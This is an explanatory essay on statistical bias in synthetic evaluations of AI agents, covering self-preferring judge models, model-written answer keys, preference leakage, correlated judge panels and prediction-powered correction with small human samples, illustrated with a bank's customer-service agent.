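More varied texts reduced the bias of all three models when the independent metric was used for scoring. When the models also judged, choosing varied texts instead of random ones reduced Gemini's bias but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's or Claude's. Filtering for variety also requires generating four times as many texts as the test needs.

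Translating from Bemba is very different from answering questions at an English support desk. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge open-ended chatbot prompts. Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English and Korean, but GPT-4.1 showed about the same self-bias in English (−0.205), Korean (−0.208) and Bemba (−0.218). The bank therefore can't assume that writing in English prevents self-bias.

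Self-bias matters less when the candidates differ a lot in quality. The three models' tests ranked three weaker open models in the same order, so any one of the tests could have been used to choose among those weaker models.

### An answer key with the model's own mistakes

A test with an answer key doesn't need a judge, but it can still favour the model that wrote it. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and of general knowledge and language understanding. They compared the results with two human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro.

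Dividing a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models adjusts for differences in test difficulty. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-made test. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own test when the reference models average 60% has a ratio of 1.10. If it matches their average on the human-made test, its ratio there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10. Measured self-bias across the seven models averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

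They then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | How they measured it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | The model rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable topics | Another model rewords and answers the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | The model writes the answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

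Wrong labels make up 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These shares are rough because the three effects overlap and add up to more than the self-bias.

Wrong labels favour the model that wrote them, as an extreme example shows. Suppose two agents each agree with careful human raters on 88 of 100 messages, and never get the same message wrong. If one agent's answers become the answer key, that agent scores 100. The other is marked wrong on its own 12 mistakes and on the 12 messages where it is right and the key is wrong, so it scores 76 even though the two agents are equally accurate.

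To reduce the bias, Yuan and colleagues have each generator draw on the topics that all the generators proposed, have a randomly chosen generator reword each question, and have each generator reconsider its labels using the others' answers. They then pool the generators' questions into one test. The more closely the results of a generator's own test match those of the pooled test, the more questions it contributes. The researchers recalculate each generator's share until the shares settle.

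| Average self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With the three changes | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| With equal pooling as well | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| With weighted pooling instead | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The results also came closer to those of the human-made benchmarks. In mathematics, the correlation between models' scores on the synthetic and human-made tests rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

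Pooling questions from several models accounted for most of the reduction in bias, mainly because each model's own questions made up a smaller share of the benchmark. A model with a bias of 0.100 on its own questions and none on the others' would have a bias of 0.033 in a pool drawn equally from three models and 0.014 in a pool drawn equally from seven. The measured figures were 0.031 and 0.008. Label accuracy, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. About one answer in nine was still wrong, but the errors no longer favoured one model so strongly.

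Some generated tests don't favour the models that wrote them. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B each wrote part of *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, and on average they scored 0.003 lower on their own cases than on the others'. Basing the benchmark on the DSM, the standard American manual of mental disorders, may have kept the models' mistakes out of the answer key.

Similar problems arise when the answer key contains opinions. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, wanted to use CIMemories, a benchmark for whether agents reveal stored facts about a user. Its labels hadn't been released, so they had GPT-5.5 decide which facts each recipient needed. GPT-5.5 decided, for example, that a performance review committee needed to know about an employee's recovery from addiction. Scored against its own labels, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of privacy violations,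 at 2.6%, compared with 9.1% and 16.7% for two Gemini models.

Tamber and colleagues suspect circularity, but GPT-5.5 may simply be more careful about what it reveals. It also revealed only 46.3% of the facts it had labelled necessary, fewer than the much smaller Qwen3-8B (47.4%). If agreement with its own labels were the whole explanation, GPT-5.5 should have done well on both measures.

### Judges that favour their students

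An agent can benefit from a judge's preferences even when the two are different models. Companies often train small models on a larger model's answers, and the small models pick up its style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the larger models judge these "students" against each other.

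Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that model $i$'s student wins when model $j$ is the judge, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

If each student wins 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. That is close to the actual result for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B as the student, which was 23.6%. For the same pair, Li and colleagues also tried judges with other relationships to the generator:

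| Relationship between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bank could therefore have this problem if it trained an agent on one model's conversations and judged it with a newer version of that model. Using GPT-4o and Llama as the pair gave scores close to zero. But the score only measures differences between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama may both be biased in similar ways.

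The judges were no better than chance at picking out their student's answers, so they didn't need to recognise their students to favour them. A small classifier, by contrast, identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers in a different style, keeping the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The training method also matters. Preference optimisation, in which the student learns from the larger model's choices between answers, gave a score of only 5.2%. Li and colleagues found less leakage on mathematics questions, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Leakage is therefore a bigger concern for the bank when a judge rates the quality of replies than when a test compares urgency scores with human ones.

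How much judges favour their own text is still in dispute. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to notice that its answer is wrong, and would then prefer that answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by checking how the judge votes when it evaluates another model instead of itself. With this control, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

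The average can also hide a problem in one part of a test. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of agents' tool use, GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by only 0.012 on average, about as much as it overrated some other models' work. But when judging whether the agent had called the tools in the right order, it overrated itself by 0.172 and every other model by at most 0.008.

### Why pooling doesn't remove shared errors

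Pooling generators or judges is the usual remedy for all these biases. To see what it can fix, split each generator's error into a part $c$ that all generators share and a part $e_g$ that is specific to generator $g$. The error of an equal pool of $T$ generators is

$$c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{g=1}^{T} e_g$$

If the generator-specific parts of the bias are independent, they tend to cancel out as the number of generators $T$ grows, but the shared part $c$ stays the same. Suppose every generator tends to write customers who are easier to help than real ones, which raises the agent's success rate by 10 points, give or take 6 depending on the generator. Pooling nine generators reduces that variation from 6 points to 2, but the estimate is still 10 points too high on average.

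In PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues had three models from different families (Qwen3.5-397B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Super-120B) write scenarios in which an agent might reveal private information. Each scenario started from a random first name, and the model then invented a profile, a story, the records the agent would find and a request from the user. All three models kept returning to health and medicine, so pooling their scenarios would have preserved the imbalance.

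Tamber and colleagues fixed this by capping each subject area at 25% of the data and rejecting stories that involved health care without declaring it. Health care still appears in 19.6% of the final 1,350 scenarios. These measures worked because the researchers had noticed the problem and could count health scenarios. Every generator's tendency to write unusually articulate customers would be harder to notice or limit.

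The same three models also selected the cases. For each scenario, they compared two replies and kept the pair only if all three agreed that at least one reply leaked something. Then 599 people labelled the remaining pairs. They could correct false alarms, but if any of the three models missed a scenario's only leak, the pair was dropped before anyone saw it. Requiring unanimous agreement therefore made the cases clearer but removed the leaks that models tend to miss.

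Models can also share a preference that people don't have. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five older models chose between a description by a person and one by a model. The models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A panel of these five judges would show almost no self-bias and still disagree with people.

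### How many judges is a panel worth?

Judges that share errors provide less information than independent judges, just as conversations that share a scenario provide less than independent conversations. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges are worth about $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers. The three judges are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones (3/2.12), even though they come from three different companies. They were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

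Larger panels don't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

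Less similar judges add more information, but they may also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a separate safety dataset, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those they tried.

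Agreement between judges can rise more than their accuracy does. Tamber and colleagues had four frontier models judge whether replies leaked private information, with and without human annotations of other replies to the same request. With the annotations, the judges' average agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.47 to 0.71. In a separate check on 60 replies, their agreement with the researchers' own careful labels rose only from 0.45 to 0.54 when they could see annotations of the other reply.

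## How can a small human sample correct a synthetic result?

Even a synthetic test that favours no particular model can mislead the bank. Its result varies by chance with the conversations it contains, and can also differ systematically from the result the bank would get with real customers. Generating more conversations reduces only the chance error, and often by less than a developer expects.

### How much evidence a synthetic test holds

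Suppose the bank generates 2,000 conversations by having each of 50 personas talk to the agent 40 times. Conversations with the same persona tend to succeed or fail together, just as conversations in the same scenario do, so the earlier formula for effective sample size works here too. Survey statisticians call its denominator, $1+(m-1)\rho$, the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to model evaluation. Here $m$ is the number of conversations per persona and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, and the 2,000 conversations are worth about 408 independent ones. For a success rate of 80%, the standard error is then 0.020, more than twice the 0.009 that the usual formula gives for 2,000. The bank could get much more out of the same number of conversations by using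 more personas:

| Personas | Conversations each | Total | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 408 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 489 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

With only 50 personas, any number of conversations is worth at most 50/0.1 = 500 independent conversations. The last row assumes that none of the 2,000 personas are near-copies of each other.

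*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the questions give an estimate only as precise as about 1,030 independent ones would. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, the standard error grew by just 10%.

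The bank doesn't have to know $\rho$ to allow for it. If every persona has the same number of conversations, it can calculate one success rate per persona and treat those 50 rates as the data. For unequal groups, Miller gives a general formula, which for large samples comes to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

To get $D_c$, the bank subtracts the overall average from the score of each conversation with persona $c$ and adds up the differences. If a persona's scores are mostly on the same side of the average, the differences don't cancel out, and the standard error grows. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups (here, personas), because with fewer the formula tends to give a standard error that is too small.

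To compare two agents, the bank should test both on the same personas and scenarios and analyse the difference between their scores on each one. If the scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with independent samples.

None of these methods removes bias. Suppose the agent succeeds with 80% of simulated customers but would succeed with 71% of real ones. The 95% interval runs from 79.2% to 80.8% with 10,000 independent simulated conversations, and from 79.9% to 80.1% with a million. Both intervals are far from 71%, and the larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

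### Subtracting the average error

The bank can estimate the bias by having people do some of the same tasks as the simulated customers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions, which they tried on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology. For an average, it takes the mean prediction over the large sample and subtracts the mean error on the small one:

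$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

For the bank, $f$ is the simulated outcome of a task (1 if the agent succeeds, 0 if it fails), and $Y$ is the outcome when a person does the same task. The $N$ tasks $\tilde X_i$ have only a simulated outcome, while the $n$ tasks $X_i$ have both.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of 10,000 runs with simulated customers. On 200 other tasks, it succeeds 79% of the time with simulated customers and 70% of the time with people. The simulated rate on those tasks is 9 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

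The estimate is 70 + (80 − 79) = 71%. It adds one point to the human result of 70% because the 200 paired tasks were slightly harder than the rest, at least for simulated customers. The simulation affects the estimate only through this adjustment, so simulated results can be far too high without biasing it, provided they are too high by the same amount, on average, in both sets of tasks.

### When the correction adds noise

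The variance of the corrected estimate has one part for each sample:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the paired differences and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the simulated outcomes, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in this example. If the paired differences have a variance of 0.10, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/200 + 0.16/10{,}000} \approx 0.023$. The 200 human results alone would give $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200} \approx 0.032$, so adding the simulation improves precision about as much as doubling the human sample. But if the variance is 0.25, the standard error is 0.036, and the bank would get a more precise estimate from the human results alone.

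In this example, a variance of 0.10 means the simulated and human outcomes differ on about 11% of tasks, and 0.25 means they differ on about 26%. The correction stops helping when they differ on about 21%. More simulated runs would barely change these results. With a million runs instead of 10,000, the lower of the two standard errors would fall only from 0.0227 to 0.0224, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 paired tasks.

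Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the loss by giving the simulation a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i)\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

A weight of 0 gives the human average, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The best weight, $\lambda^*$, is higher when simulated and human outcomes vary together more closely. These are the results for the bank:

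| Method | Standard error, variance 0.10 | Standard error, variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Human results alone | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Correction with weight 1 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| Correction with the best weight | 0.022 (λ = 0.82) | 0.031 (λ = 0.37) |

With the weaker simulation, the estimate becomes 70 + 0.37 × 1, or about 70.4%. The bank has to estimate the weight from the paired tasks, so the weight is unreliable when there are few such tasks.

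### How much a simulation can save

The saving depends on $r$, the correlation between simulated and human outcomes on the same tasks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning such a study, where $N$ now counts all the tasks:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2(1 - n/N)}$$

In Arawjo's computer experiments with 1,000 items, a squared correlation of 0.4 made the human sample as useful as one about 1.5 times its size. Below 0.2, the gain could be close to zero. The size of the human sample matters too. With 30 human labels, 300 model scores and a squared correlation of 0.4, the bank gains the equivalent of only 17 more human labels.

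When each run is scored as a success or failure, even an ideal simulator gives a limited gain. Suppose the agent's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each task's success rate is exactly the same with simulated customers as with people. One simulated run and one human run of the same task will still often differ by luck, so $r^2$ is only 0.11. The 200 human results then give the same precision as 225 would without simulation. Simulated runs are cheap, so it makes sense for the bank to run each task many times in simulation and use the average as $f$. This raises $r^2$ to 0.33, and the 200 human results then give the precision of 300. To do much better, the bank would need tasks on which the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

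Real simulators match people less closely. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, US participants succeeded only about eight percentage points more often on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation than on tasks that always failed there. The comparison uses only three tasks at each level, so it is only suggestive, but such a weak relationship would do very little to reduce the amount of human data needed.

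### Corrections in published studies

The clearest test with simulated people comes from surveys. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, had four fairly small models predict people's answers to one question about diet and two about economics and politics. They corrected the predictions with the real answers of 100 participants. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value, and how much the correction changed the effective size of the human sample:

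| How the model simulated people | Error, uncorrected | Error, weight 1 | Error, tuned weight | Effective sample, weight 1 | Effective sample, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 56% | 11% | 4% | −32% | +4% |
| Persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | −36% | +7% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey's past answers | 35% | 7% | 3% | −37% | +2% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey questions | 86% | 19% | 3% | −43% | +1% |

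Nearly all of the large fall in error comes from having 100 real answers. With the tuned weight, adding the simulated answers was equivalent, on average, to having at most 107 real answers, so using the 100 alone would have been almost as accurate. The best single result was a gain of 14%, for personas on the diet question. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the simulated answers contributed little to the estimates.

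The error that Krsteski and colleagues call "bias" is the distance between the estimate and the truth, so it includes chance error. The correction is also unbiased when the weight is 1, so the larger errors in that column probably come from the noise that the simulation added.

In one study that divided 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting its results, error was lowest when 20% went to training. A developer who uses all the human data to improve the simulator has none left to measure its remaining bias.

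A correction can also prevent a false finding. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six language models graded 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Their average grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of the essays (a weighted kappa of 0.66). A standard test on the models' grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed none (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and slightly underrated those on another. After a correction based on 30 human grades per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of essays, it found a false difference in 5.0% of them, as expected for a test at the 5% level. With the correction, 30 human grades per topic were about as informative as 47 would have been without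 the models' grades.

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In Arawjo's computer experiments with graded scales, false alarms were most common when agreement was high. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected judge gives a more precise result than human labels alone only for some combinations of the judge's accuracy and the true success rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search rankings, where people rate single documents but the score belongs to the whole list of results. There would be a similar problem if the bank's staff checked single replies but the bank wanted a success rate for whole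 conversations.

Many researchers instead check a simulation against people in one setting and then rely on it without correction in another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this is acceptable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. They cite an attempt to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulation that finds an effect almost every time will match most published findings, so the 81% is much weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

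### Choosing the human sample

The correction removes bias only if the paired tasks are a random sample of the tasks that the bank cares about. If staff pick the easy ones, the measured gap applies to easy tasks. The corrected result also depends on who the people are. Zhou and colleagues had people and simulators do the same 165 tasks with the same agent, which is the kind of data the correction needs. But the people were paid participants playing customers, so a result corrected with this data would predict the agent's success with such participants. To predict success with its own customers, the bank would need to collect their real problems and turn them into tasks for the simulated user.

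The bank also can't use the paired tasks to improve the simulated user. If it rewrites the persona prompts until the simulation matches people on those 200 tasks, the gap measured there will be smaller than the gap on the other 10,000. Arawjo warns that even adjusting the prompt after looking through the disagreements has this effect, and recommends using a separate set of human data to improve the prompt.

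The correction improves on the human sample alone only if the simulation's predictions reflect differences between individual cases. Arawjo gives the example of synthetic users who try a product and fill in a questionnaire. If the model is given only the version of the product it is rating, it makes the same prediction for every participant, and the corrected estimate equals the human average. The method might work if each synthetic user were based on a particular participant, but Arawjo leaves that to future research.

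Finally, each scenario that matters needs enough of its own human data. The gap between simulated and real success can change direction between hard and moderate tasks, so subtracting one average gap from every group would make some estimates worse. Krsteski and colleagues found this on the diet question, where a single overall correction reduced the error for six of the seven reported groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

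If the bank divides 200 paired tasks in proportion to its traffic, the scam scenario, at 5%, gets ten. With a variance of 0.25, the gap for that scenario has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/10} \approx 0.16$, which is too large to be useful. With 100 scam tasks, it would be 0.05. The bank should oversample the rare scenarios, correct each one separately, and then weight the results by real traffic. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group and reports no corrected statistics for groups with fewer than 15. Meeting the recommendation takes 90 paired tasks for three scenarios, or 450 for every combination of three scenarios and five urgency scores.

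### Predicting the results of 40 A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company shows each of two versions of a page to a different random group of real users and compares what the groups do. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) checked whether personas could predict the winners of 40 past A/B tests of visual designs in online shopping. Half measured clicks and half measured subscriptions.

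The team at Amazon built 935 personas from anonymised records of shoppers' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read one persona at a time, saw both versions of the design in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10. The version with the higher average rating was the predicted winner. The researchers also tried other personas, and two versions in which the model gave a single answer without a population of personas:

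| Personas | Click tests right, of 20 | Subscription tests right, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's shopping records | 15 | 16 |
| Public shopping records | 14 | 18 |
| Social science surveys | 12 | 15 |
| Film ratings | 13 | 12 |
| Only the demographics from Amazon's personas | 13 | 6 |
| One generic shopper | 8 | 12 |
| No persona | 9 | 13 |

Amazon's personas picked the winner in 31 of the 40 tests, or 78%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 88%. Personas built from public shopping records did just as well, with 32. Benomar and colleagues conclude that personas should come from the same domain as the test. The lower totals for personas built from surveys (27) and film ratings (25) fit that conclusion, but a gap of a few tests could easily be due to chance.

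The comparison with no persona is not quite fair, because it compares one answer with an average of 935. Averaging over random orders also cancels any preference for the version shown first, which can still affect a single answer. But averaging alone doesn't explain the result, because 935 personas with only demographics got just 19 tests right.

The number of personas hardly mattered. Random samples of 500 did about as well as all 935, and even 100 remained competitive. This would be expected if most of the error is bias that all the personas share. More personas also can't reduce the uncertainty about the method's accuracy, which comes from having only 40 real tests.

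The researchers also compared the 935 personas, which came from very active shoppers, with 935 from a more representative sample. The active shoppers' personas got 15 click tests right against 12, which the researchers call a statistically significant difference. But their t-test would give a significant result only if the two sets disagreed on exactly three tests, all in favour of the active shoppers. If neither set were better, three disagreements would all favour the active shoppers one time in eight. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on normal approximations, as the t-test does here, with fewer than a few hundred data points. On subscription tests, the two sets did equally well.

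The question format made a larger difference than the source of the personas. When the model rated each version without seeing the other, it got only 17 of the 40 tests right. The 78% for the best format is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose that format using the same 40 tests. With Claude Opus, the same format got 60%. The researchers also left out tests without a clear winner, which would be the hardest to predict.

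They suggest using the simulation to choose which designs to test live. Suppose the bank has 100 new designs for its help page, of which 20 are better than the current one, and the simulation is right 78% of the time about both good and bad designs. It would recommend about 33 designs, of which about 16 would be better. The share of good designs among those tested live would rise from 20% to 47%, and the bank would run a third as many live tests. The bank would also discard four or five of the 20 good designs without trying them on customers.
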